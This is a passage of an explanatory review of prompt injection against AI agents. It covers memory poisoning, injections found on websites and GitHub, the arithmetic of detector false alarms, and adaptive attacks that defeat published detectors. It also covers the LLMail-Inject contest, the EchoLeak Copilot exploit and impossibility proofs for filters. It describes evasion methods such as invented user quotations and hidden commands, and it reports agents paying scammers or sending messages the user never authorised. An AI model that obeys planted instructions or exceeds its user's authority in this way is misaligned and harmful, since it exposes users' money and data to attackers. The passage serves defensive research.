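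Two experiments cited in *AI Agent Traps* suggest that attacks on an agent's memory are practical. In one, researchers altered a small share of an agent's stored records so that a chosen phrase would make the agent retrieve them. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the agent otherwise behaved almost normally. In the other, the attacker had no access to the memory and planted false records just by interacting with the agent.

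### What people have found on live sites

Most of the injections on the public web come from site owners who want to annoy or block AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections in an archive of 1.2 billion web addresses, and the sites' operators had written about 80% of them. Adding two other sources brought the total to 15,387, of which 87% were invisible to people. More than half were instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers, and only 13 were attempts to extract data.

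Google scanned the same archive and reported a similar mixture in April 2026, including many pranks and attempts to promote a business. It found little sophistication but a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 documented 22 techniques in a March report on attacks on live websites, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*.

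On GitHub, attacks are rare but more precisely aimed. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in bug reports and proposed changes, about one per 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a particular agent the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied the project first. The most common aim was to steal passwords or access tokens. When the researchers replayed the attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Stripping HTML comments reduced that to zero, so simple sanitisation stops these attacks as written, but an attacker who expected it could put the text outside the comments.

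Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes the clearest attempts to take money. One website posed as documentation for a programming library, and its creators filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking. Text placed off-screen and in the page's metadata told agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence. Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool with no spending limit, and four paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The company linked ten GitHub repositories to similar sites.

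A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to treat it as the official address. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was available for comparison. When the real one was unavailable, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake if it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it if it appeared alone.

Zscaler ran its payment test in a sandbox, so the test doesn't show that anyone's agent has paid the scammers. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam requested, so those payments may have come from earlier frauds.

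All these counts are probably too low. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they may have missed other languages, unfamiliar wording and cloaked pages. Nakibly and Babo's method doesn't depend on wording, but it covers only hidden text. Neither study could look inside private mailboxes, where Barracuda and Sublime Security found their examples.

### Counting the combinations

A defender who wants to test a filter properly has to cover more than routes. Take the nine routes above, six formats (visible text, hidden markup, metadata, encoded text, images and audio) and twenty languages:

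$$9 \times 6 \times 20 = 1{,}080 \text{ combinations.}$$

Some of these combinations can't occur, such as audio in a tool description. But the total also leaves out variations in wording, payloads split into several pieces, and whether the payload gives a command or states a false fact. Franklin calls the attack surface "combinatorial".

Each combination needs many tests. If 1% of attacks got past the filter, the probability that it would block all of $n$ independent attempts would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches 299. Testing every combination to that standard would take about 323,000 attempts, and the filter would have to block all of them.

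The task is smaller than this suggests, because a filter that works in English will often work in French too. Experiments are needed to show how well detectors generalise once attackers adapt. But an attacker can concentrate on whichever combination the filter handles worst, so the defender has to find that combination first.

The list of routes also changes, because some agents can connect to a new tool or load a new skill file during a task. By the same count, one new route adds 120 combinations. If an office connects its assistant to a new accounting package on Wednesday, tests run on Monday won't have covered any of those combinations.

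## How well do injection detectors work once the attacker adapts?

A detector learns from examples what attacks look like, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each of those combinations. A good detector catches most attacks that resemble its examples and rarely blocks harmless input. Attackers who study a particular detector usually get past it, though some detectors make them work much harder than others.

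### Examples, a score and a threshold

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a detector by training DeBERTa, a small language model, to tell 61,089 harmless texts from 15,666 injections. They took most of the texts from public datasets and had a language model write extra injections in formats such as emails, tables and log files. The resulting classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and the software blocks any text that scores higher.

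Instead of training a detector, a developer can ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. Such an "LLM judge" is much slower. In Li and Liu's comparison, GPT-4o took about 7.9 seconds per text, while their classifier took 0.015 seconds. A third design, TaskTracker, compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads outside text and looks for signs that the model's task has changed. Some detectors check an agent's proposed action instead of the text it has read.

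A text-reading detector usually sits between the tools and the context window. In the invoice task, it would score each email before the model read it. If the detector flags an email, the software either drops it or stops and asks a person. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, counts the user's task as blocked in both cases.

Lowering a detector's blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. To catch every attack tested in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the detector PIGuard would have had to block 91.6% of harmless documents. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard caught only 22.8% of attacks at a setting that blocked 3% of harmless text, a rate the researchers considered too high for practical use. A detector can score most attacks higher than most harmless texts and still have no threshold that is practical for a business,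 so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) measures the ranking and the blocking decisions separately.

### False alarms on harmless text

Many injections contain the word "ignore", so a classifier may learn to treat the word as a warning sign. It then flags a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore an error message. Li and Liu wrote a test called NotInject to measure this mistake, using 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three words common in injections. Prompt Guard flagged over 99% of them, and a popular detector from Protect AI flagged 43%.

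To reduce the problem in their own detector, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. They added 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. It then flagged about 13% of NotInject and caught 77% of the attacks in their other tests.

Several newer models built to catch harmful requests in general do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that their false positive rates range from 0% to 10.62%. The highest rate was Granite's, on sentences with three trigger words.

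But harmless real-world text can be harder to classify correctly than sentences written for a test. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. It still flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related texts they took from public collections. Adding harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the sentences written for the test, but many remained on the public texts. They chose those texts for their difficulty, so an ordinary office would probably see fewer false alarms.

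Liu measured false alarms on the material an agent's detector screens, replaying the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a customer service simulation. No attacks were present, so every alarm was false. Across 15 detectors, the share of harmless outputs flagged ranged from none to over 90%. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a one-line message confirming a password change, and its false alarms would have blocked 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on the kind of text agents read, blocked none of the AgentDojo tasks and 1.6% of those in τ-bench.

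So developers can fix much of the false-alarm problem, at least on simulated data. Detection generalises less well across benchmarks. Liu set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives, then measured the share of attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on BIPIA but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100.0% on τ-bench, but 37.7% on BIPIA.

PIGuard's training data explains its result, since it included 1,116 complete BIPIA emails, tables and code answers. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the attacks that used instructions it had never seen, so having seen them didn't help. It seems to have learned the kind of document it trained on more than the attacks. All of Liu's attacks came from fixed lists, so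 the study treats its detection rates as upper limits.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages a day, and one page in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In ten days, the agent reads 10,000 pages, of which about one is malicious. The detector will probably catch that page, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is real is

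$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about one in 100.

An estimate of one malicious page in 10,000 may be too high for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues' count comes to about one injection per 100,000 web addresses, although they probably missed some. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The share of real alarms could be much higher in a mailbox that criminals target.

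Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change these results. For half the alarms to be real in the first example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent harmless texts, its true rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 texts. Liu's AgentDojo set had 339 harmless outputs, so raising no false alarms on it rules out only rates above about 0.9%.

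The same detector misses 1% of attacks, so an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later tries may be better.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers often test a defence with attacks that worked before the defence existed. In one version, which *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* calls non-adaptive, they optimise attacks against an undefended model, then switch on the defence and measure how many still work. They don't optimise the attacks to evade the defence.

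*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The paper was written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

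| Family | How the defences work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Train the model further on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; Meta SecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | Put a separate detector around the model | PromptGuard, 94%; Protect AI and Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
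| Secret knowledge | Run a hidden check that an injection should disturb | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, above 80% |

The percentages aren't comparable across defences because the tests used different tasks and models. RPO and Circuit Breakers, for instance, defend against jailbreaks. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, and the attack got past that defence in every case.

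The attacks used four search methods, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing text, scoring the result and improving the best attempts. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attempts and uses a language model to write variations on them. The fourth method was an online competition in which over 500 people wrote attacks for $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each.

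The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of each of the four detectors when the agent uses Gemini-2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template. The last column gives the median number of tries the evolutionary search needed to succeed, excluding scenarios where it never did.

| Detector | Utility | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Tries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
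| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard (here the second version of Meta's detector) barely disrupted the agent's legitimate work, but it also stopped almost no attacks. PIGuard stopped every attempt at the fixed attack but also blocked nearly half of the agent's legitimate work. A better threshold might have helped PromptGuard, since Liu's study found that the same detector could catch 69.4% of fixed AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

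The researchers gave the search the detector's score after each attempt, which many real attackers wouldn't have, and allowed it up to 800 tries. But anyone can download PIGuard or Protect AI's detector and practise on a private copy.

Hiding how the MELON detector works gave little extra protection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as caused by the outside text. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know about the check. An attacker who knew how it worked could write text that took effect only in the real run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

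Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result some months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each one. For the detectors, they optimised the planted text to deceive both the agent and the detector. Protect AI's detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught only 1% of the adapted ones with one agent and 10% with the other. Those agents used small open models, and the attackers had full access to the models and defences, so the result is close to a worst case.

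### A public contest with 461,640 attempts

Microsoft ran a contest called LLMail-Inject that gave attackers less access and more time. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message its user hadn't requested. They knew which defences it used, saw which steps of each attempt had worked, and faced no penalty for failing. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 submissions from 839 people over two phases.

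Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded from start to finish. That rate makes the defences look stronger than they were, because it includes every failed draft. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many teams eventually succeeded. The table gives results for a scenario in which the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The last column shows the average number of failed tries by successful teams across all first-phase scenarios.

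| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average tries before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All defences together | 17% | – |

The text classifier was Prompt Shield, a commercial Microsoft product. The LLM judge did much better, but its results show how misleading a detection rate can be. When the researchers later ran it on every first-phase email that had triggered the assistant's email tool, it flagged 99.4% of them. Yet about a third of the teams that attacked it in the data-theft scenario succeeded. A team needed only one success, and the 99.4% includes emails aimed at other defences and attempts that their writers later improved.

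In the contest, emails that the detectors flagged triggered the tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those that got through. Wording that hides an attack from the detector seems to make the attack less effective on the assistant, so a detector can reduce the damage even from attacks it misses.

In the second phase, Microsoft improved several defences at once and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its attacks still got through when the researchers combined detectors. The contest defences may have been stronger, or the 218 new participants and any returning ones may just have needed more than five weeks to beat them. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. The organisers kept each detector's false positive rate below 5%, but three detectors at that limit would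 together block about 14% of harmless emails if their mistakes were unrelated.

The participants couldn't read the assistant's replies. The grand prize winner said in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* that a real attacker would first test attacks on their own accounts.

### Attackers who learn only whether they succeeded

*AutoDojo*, from June 2026, gave its simulated attacker even less information. The attacker isn't told which defence is in use and can only count successes, as a real thief could by watching money arrive in an account. It has six rounds, in which a language model analyses the earlier attempts, proposes reasons they failed and writes a new one.

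That was enough to get past some detectors that had looked secure. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. The success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a model that removes injected text. The results also depended on the agent's model. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, adapted attacks against PIGuard succeeded only 4.6% of the time.

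System-level defences, which limit what an agent may do however an attack is worded, did better. AutoDojo tested four of these, and the adapted attacks rarely succeeded more than 10% of the time against any of them. The weakest relied partly on a language model to judge whether text conflicted with the user's task. Most of the defences also reduced utility. One cut it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5, while two others lowered it by at most 7 percentage points on any model.

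The detectors worked less well when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user let the outside text determine the action. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attacker can add an item that reads like the rest, so a detector trained to spot suspicious commands has little to find.

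Adapting an attack also takes less skill than it used to. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave AI coding assistants such as Claude Code the source code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON. The assistants worked out how the defences operated and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way past a detector that was already protecting paying customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and internal files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data to an outside server. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

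Microsoft had a classifier to catch emails containing prompt injections. The researchers got past it by writing the email as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, without the obvious commands to an AI that the classifier would have flagged. They then had to bypass further controls on the links and images in Copilot's answers before any data could leave.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. The case doesn't establish how often the classifier failed, because Reddy and Gujral don't say how many attacks it stopped. But it shows that careful wording can defeat a commercial detector as well as a research one, and that the attackers had more work to do after getting past it.

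### What a detector is still worth

Even if all of these results hold, there is a case for using detectors. A small classifier takes a few hundredths of a second or less to check an email, and a developer can add one without changing the agent. Google's scan of the public web found mostly crude injections, which a detector can stop even if an expert could get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* itself calls detectors limited but useful, because they can block unsophisticated attacks.

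Detectors also increase the number of tries an attacker needs, although the increase can be small. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of tries needed for a success from 13 to 46. If each try is an email to a real company, 45 failures might give someone time to notice. But if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same agent and detector, a program can make the 46 tries automatically, and the company will see only the last one. A detector's value therefore depends partly on whether attackers can practise beforehand, which success rates don't measure.

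A detector is worth installing if its false alarms are rare and the agent would be reasonably safe without it. It helps much less against a false account number in a supplier's emailed invoice. The invoice contains no command, trigger word or strange formatting, so a detector that reads only that email can do little better than guess whether the number is right.

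## Is there a limit in principle on what a filter can catch?

Test results alone can't settle whether a perfect filter is possible, because developers can replace a detector that fails. Several researchers have tried to settle it with proofs, which rest on different obstacles. An attacker can write a message in a form that the filter doesn't recognise, or in one that takes more computing power to read than the filter has. A filter may also read an email perfectly but lack a fact it needs, such as who owns a bank account. This last obstacle is the most serious in the invoice task, because the attacker doesn't have to disguise anything.

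### Messages in code and in pieces

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which judge the form of a text, from semantic rules, which judge its meaning. "Block anything containing a word on this list" is syntactic, and "block anything that explains how to commit tax fraud" is semantic. Software can apply the syntactic rule exactly, but advice on tax fraud that avoids the listed words will get through. Most injection detectors attempt something closer to a semantic rule.

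Glukhov and colleagues base one of their arguments on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is of a given kind, unless the answer is the same for all programs. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless by what they would do. Language models accept programs and program-like instructions as input, so the same limit applies to a filter that judges those inputs by their effects. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because inputs have a maximum length and computers have limited memory.

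Their other argument does work for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and the user can decode it. If a text is forbidden, an encoded copy should also be forbidden for anyone who can read the code. But for any forbidden text $y$ and any permitted text $x$, some reversible code $g$ gives $g(y) = x$. For instance, two people could agree that "The roses arrived" means "Pay the second account". A filter that checks only "The roses arrived" can't rule out that meaning, so to be certain of blocking every forbidden message, it would have to block everything.

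This proof is about a user who extracts forbidden material from a model's output. In an indirect injection, the agent has to decode the message itself. The coded message is harmless if the agent doesn't have the key, and if the attacker supplies the key in the email, a filter can read it too. Glukhov and colleagues don't extend the proof to input filters, and rely instead on the argument from Rice's theorem for those. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about agents than the paper's general conclusions suggest.

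Splitting a message carries over better. A user who wants ransomware can request its functions one at a time, in separate conversations, and each function may be harmless alone. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two outputs still lets a user extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. The user must know how the pieces fit together, which may be the hard part, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that an agent's tool may assemble them instead. The two emails about a supplier's new finance partner work similarly, because the agent combines them when it makes the payment.

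Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out how far the argument from Rice's theorem reaches. For a model that could output any finite text, a filter with no misses and no false alarms is possible exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. But if output length is limited, the list of forbidden texts is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an enormous table. This doesn't contradict the proof about codes, because the table covers a fixed list of texts, while that proof lets the list depend on what the reader can decode.

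Amer and colleagues also warn against applying their result to every agent that reads documents. Their proof about harmful messages assumes a reader that carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and an agent that sometimes obeys a planted command does not meet that assumption.

### Filters that compute less than the model

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, which keeps them fast. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker can exploit this difference in size, at least against a specially built model.

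Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator picks two secret prime numbers $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n = pq$ together with a starting number $r$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which means squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without $p$ and $q$ must do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help much. The creator can first reduce the exponent to $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ and then compute $r^e \bmod n$.

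With $p = 5$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and a million squarings, $(p-1)(q-1) = 40$, and $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 40. The creator therefore only has to compute $2^{16} \bmod 55 = 31$, which takes four squarings. Real puzzles use far larger primes because anyone can factor 55.

An attacker can hide a command inside an innocent-looking prompt. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words. The attacker's program does the same, but uses the digits of a puzzle and an encrypted command in place of the random choices. Those digits look random, so the prompt looks like one written in the usual way. The target model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle to get the key, decrypts the command and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

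The theorem starts from any language model $M$ and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. It establishes that there is an altered model $M'$ and a way of disguising commands with these properties:

- $M'$ responds to a disguised command almost exactly as $M$ would respond to the command itself.
- On harmless prompts, $M'$ nearly always behaves the same as $M$.
- A filter that runs much faster than $M'$ can't distinguish disguised commands from harmless prompts much better than by guessing.

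"Much faster" here means that if solving the puzzle takes about $t$ steps, the filter's running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, then for a puzzle of a trillion steps, the proof would cover only filters limited to about a million steps. The result depends on the unproved assumption that nobody can greatly speed up repeated squaring without knowing the primes. Decades of experience support this assumption for ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle.

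The main weakness is that $M'$ is designed to find and obey hidden commands. Ball and colleagues concede that it is contrived, but argue that contrived flaws in cryptography have later become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack that exploited a weakness once thought artificial to steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model contains such a mechanism. The theorem rules out a fast external filter that would protect every possible model.

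The theorem also doesn't cover filters that have as much computing power as the model or can read its internal calculations. It therefore doesn't apply to MELON, which runs the whole agent twice, or TaskTracker, which reads activations. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model raises the problem of making the filter itself trustworthy. They also prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with much more computing time than the model can fail.

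Another of their theorems shows that if a watermark hidden in text can survive a sanitiser's edits, a hidden command can too, again for a specially built model. Some watermarks do survive certain kinds of editing. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for sanitisers that leave safe text unchanged and rewrite similar inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't cover detectors that block text instead of rewriting it.

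### Contextual integrity

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026, revised November) bases its argument on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The argument doesn't depend on codes or on limits on computing power.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its social setting, and rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. A tenant can give a landlord details of their finances without any loss of privacy, but a friend who tells others about your troubled marriage breaks a norm, even though you shared the information willingly. Judging a flow requires specifying five parameters, and changing any of them can change the verdict.

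Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. Applied to the invoice task, the parameters look like this:

| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | Answer in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| Recipient | Who receives the result? | Whoever owns the bank account |
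| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved? | The company whose money it is |
| Information type | What action or transfer is it? | A payment for work done |
| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The user's request to pay the invoices that are due |

On this view, an injection usually supplies a false value for one of the parameters, and the action would be appropriate if that value were true. A command to ignore earlier instructions misrepresents the authority, and the false account number misrepresents the recipient. An attacker can also try to sway the agent's judgement without falsifying any parameter, for example by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If that is true, a quick reply may be what the user wants.

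The theory shows why removing commands isn't enough, but an agent can't use it to tell which claims are true. If an email says the head of department has approved a refund, the agent needs to know whether the approval happened. A filter that deleted such sentences would also delete genuine approvals.

### Two situations that look the same

Suppose a supplier's email says that the company has changed banks, and includes an invoice with the new account number. In situation $w^+$, this is true and the user would want the agent to pay. In situation $w^-$, an attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sent an identical email, but the attacker owns the account. The agent can confirm that the email came from the supplier's mailbox, which is true in both situations, but it has no way to find out who owns the account.

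Write $O(w)$ for everything the agent has to go on in situation $w$, including its memory, the output of its tools and the results of any checks. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent will take an action $a$ after observing $O(w)$. Here $a$ is paying the invoice. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The agent observes the same thing in both situations, so $O(w^+) = O(w^-) = o$.
2. It therefore pays with the same probability in both, $p = \pi(o, a)$.
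3. In $w^-$ it pays the thief with probability $p$, and in $w^+$ it fails to pay the supplier with probability $1 - p$.
4. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

If an agent can't tell a thief's request to pay a new account from a supplier's genuine one, it can refuse the thief only by refusing the supplier too. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that pays 30% of the time falls for 30% of these thefts and withholds 70% of the genuine payments.

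Adding a detector changes $p$, but it can't make $p$ differ between the two situations, because the detector receives the same email in both. A more intelligent model can't tell the two situations apart either if it observes the same thing in both. In this respect the result is stronger than the time-lock theorem, which doesn't apply to a filter with enough computing power.

The mathematics is almost trivial, though, and the theorem applies only where such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't establish that they exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control.

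### Emails that claim the user's permission

To test how existing detectors and models handle such claims, they generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, with one clause different in each pair. In one version, the clause asserted that somebody had already authorised the recipient's AI assistant to reply. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used the typical vocabulary of injections.

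They ran two of Meta's detectors on the emails and measured the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it gave the harmless text the higher score slightly more often than not. Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

These results don't confirm the theorem, because the two emails in a pair aren't identical. A developer could probably train a detector to recognise claims of prior authorisation. But it would flag true claims as well as false ones, and only the user's account could distinguish them.

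Next they compared Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained further to resist prompt injection. Both models could send emails. In some trials the user had asked only for a summary, so the right behaviour was to send nothing.

| Model | Sent a reply to a neutral email | Sent a reply to an email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

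SecAlign did much worse, mainly because both models failed to respect the limits of the user's request. The false claims raised each model's rate by only three or four percentage points. When the user did authorise replies, both models sent them in over 97% of cases.

Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people wrote for the LLMail-Inject contest. But when told to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign 54.6%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training taught it to disregard injections, which would also make it worse at warning the user about them.

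One experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the email assistant and the attacker. After each failure, the attacker rewrote its email using feedback from a third model that judged the assistant's responses. For each of 150 scenarios, it had three independent runs of up to 15 tries. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67%, or one in 150, for the original emails. Its first email worked 61.4% of the time.

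The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. The assistant had recognised a plain claim of authorisation as an injection, but it treated the invented quotation as something the user had "explicitly stated". Without further changes, the best emails also deceived Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

The set-up favoured the attacker. The assistant had instructions to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user, and the attacker could read those instructions. Any email the assistant sent counted as a success, however harmless its content. An assistant that will confirm receipt of a contract might still refuse to transfer money, so 96.7% is not an estimate of how often a false invoice would work.

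### What more information can do

An invented quotation is also quite easy to check, because a program could search for the quoted message in the user's mail server's record of what the user sent. If the agent receives the result, the genuine and the invented message no longer look the same to it, and the theorem doesn't apply.

A company could keep a list of its suppliers' account numbers and check each invoice against it. This would expose the false account number in the original example, where the supplier hadn't changed banks. A cryptographic signature on the email could show that it came from the supplier, which would stop an attacker who only imitates the supplier's address.

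Each check leaves some pairs indistinguishable. The list can't confirm a new supplier's first invoice or a genuine change of bank. A signature can't expose an attacker who controls the supplier's signing system, or a dishonest employee there. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes a similar point about defences that limit what untrusted sources can influence. Those defences still need a classifier to deal with insiders and wrongly labelled sources. A phone call to a number the company already has would resolve many of the remaining cases, but the agent would then no longer be paying invoices by itself.

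Two further experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, which involved no deliberate attack, suggest that information about the user's wishes also helps. In 300 scenarios, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who later asked for something outside that permission. Without a history of earlier requests, three models carried out the improper request in 29.9% to 36.2% of cases. After one to ten proper requests, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 29.9% to 7.0%, but it was still about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

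In the other experiment, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task the user had authorised and to send an outsider a message the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Many of these failures were therefore avoidable and should not be attributed to an impossibility theorem.

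### Worst cases and ordinary rates

These proofs concern the worst case and don't establish what share of attacks will succeed. Amer and colleagues use a simple construction to show that a filter can misclassify infinitely many texts and still have a very low average error. For any pattern of ordinary use, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what appears. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists in principle, but nobody has a general method for building one.

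Attackers don't choose their texts at random, however, so a low average error offers little reassurance. Amer and colleagues put a lower limit of $\alpha\sigma\lambda$ on the expected loss per use of a system, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, $\sigma$ the probability that the attack succeeds, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss from a success. Suppose one email in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of those attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $50,000. The expected loss is then at least $2.50 per email, or $750 a week for an office that receives 300 emails a week. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

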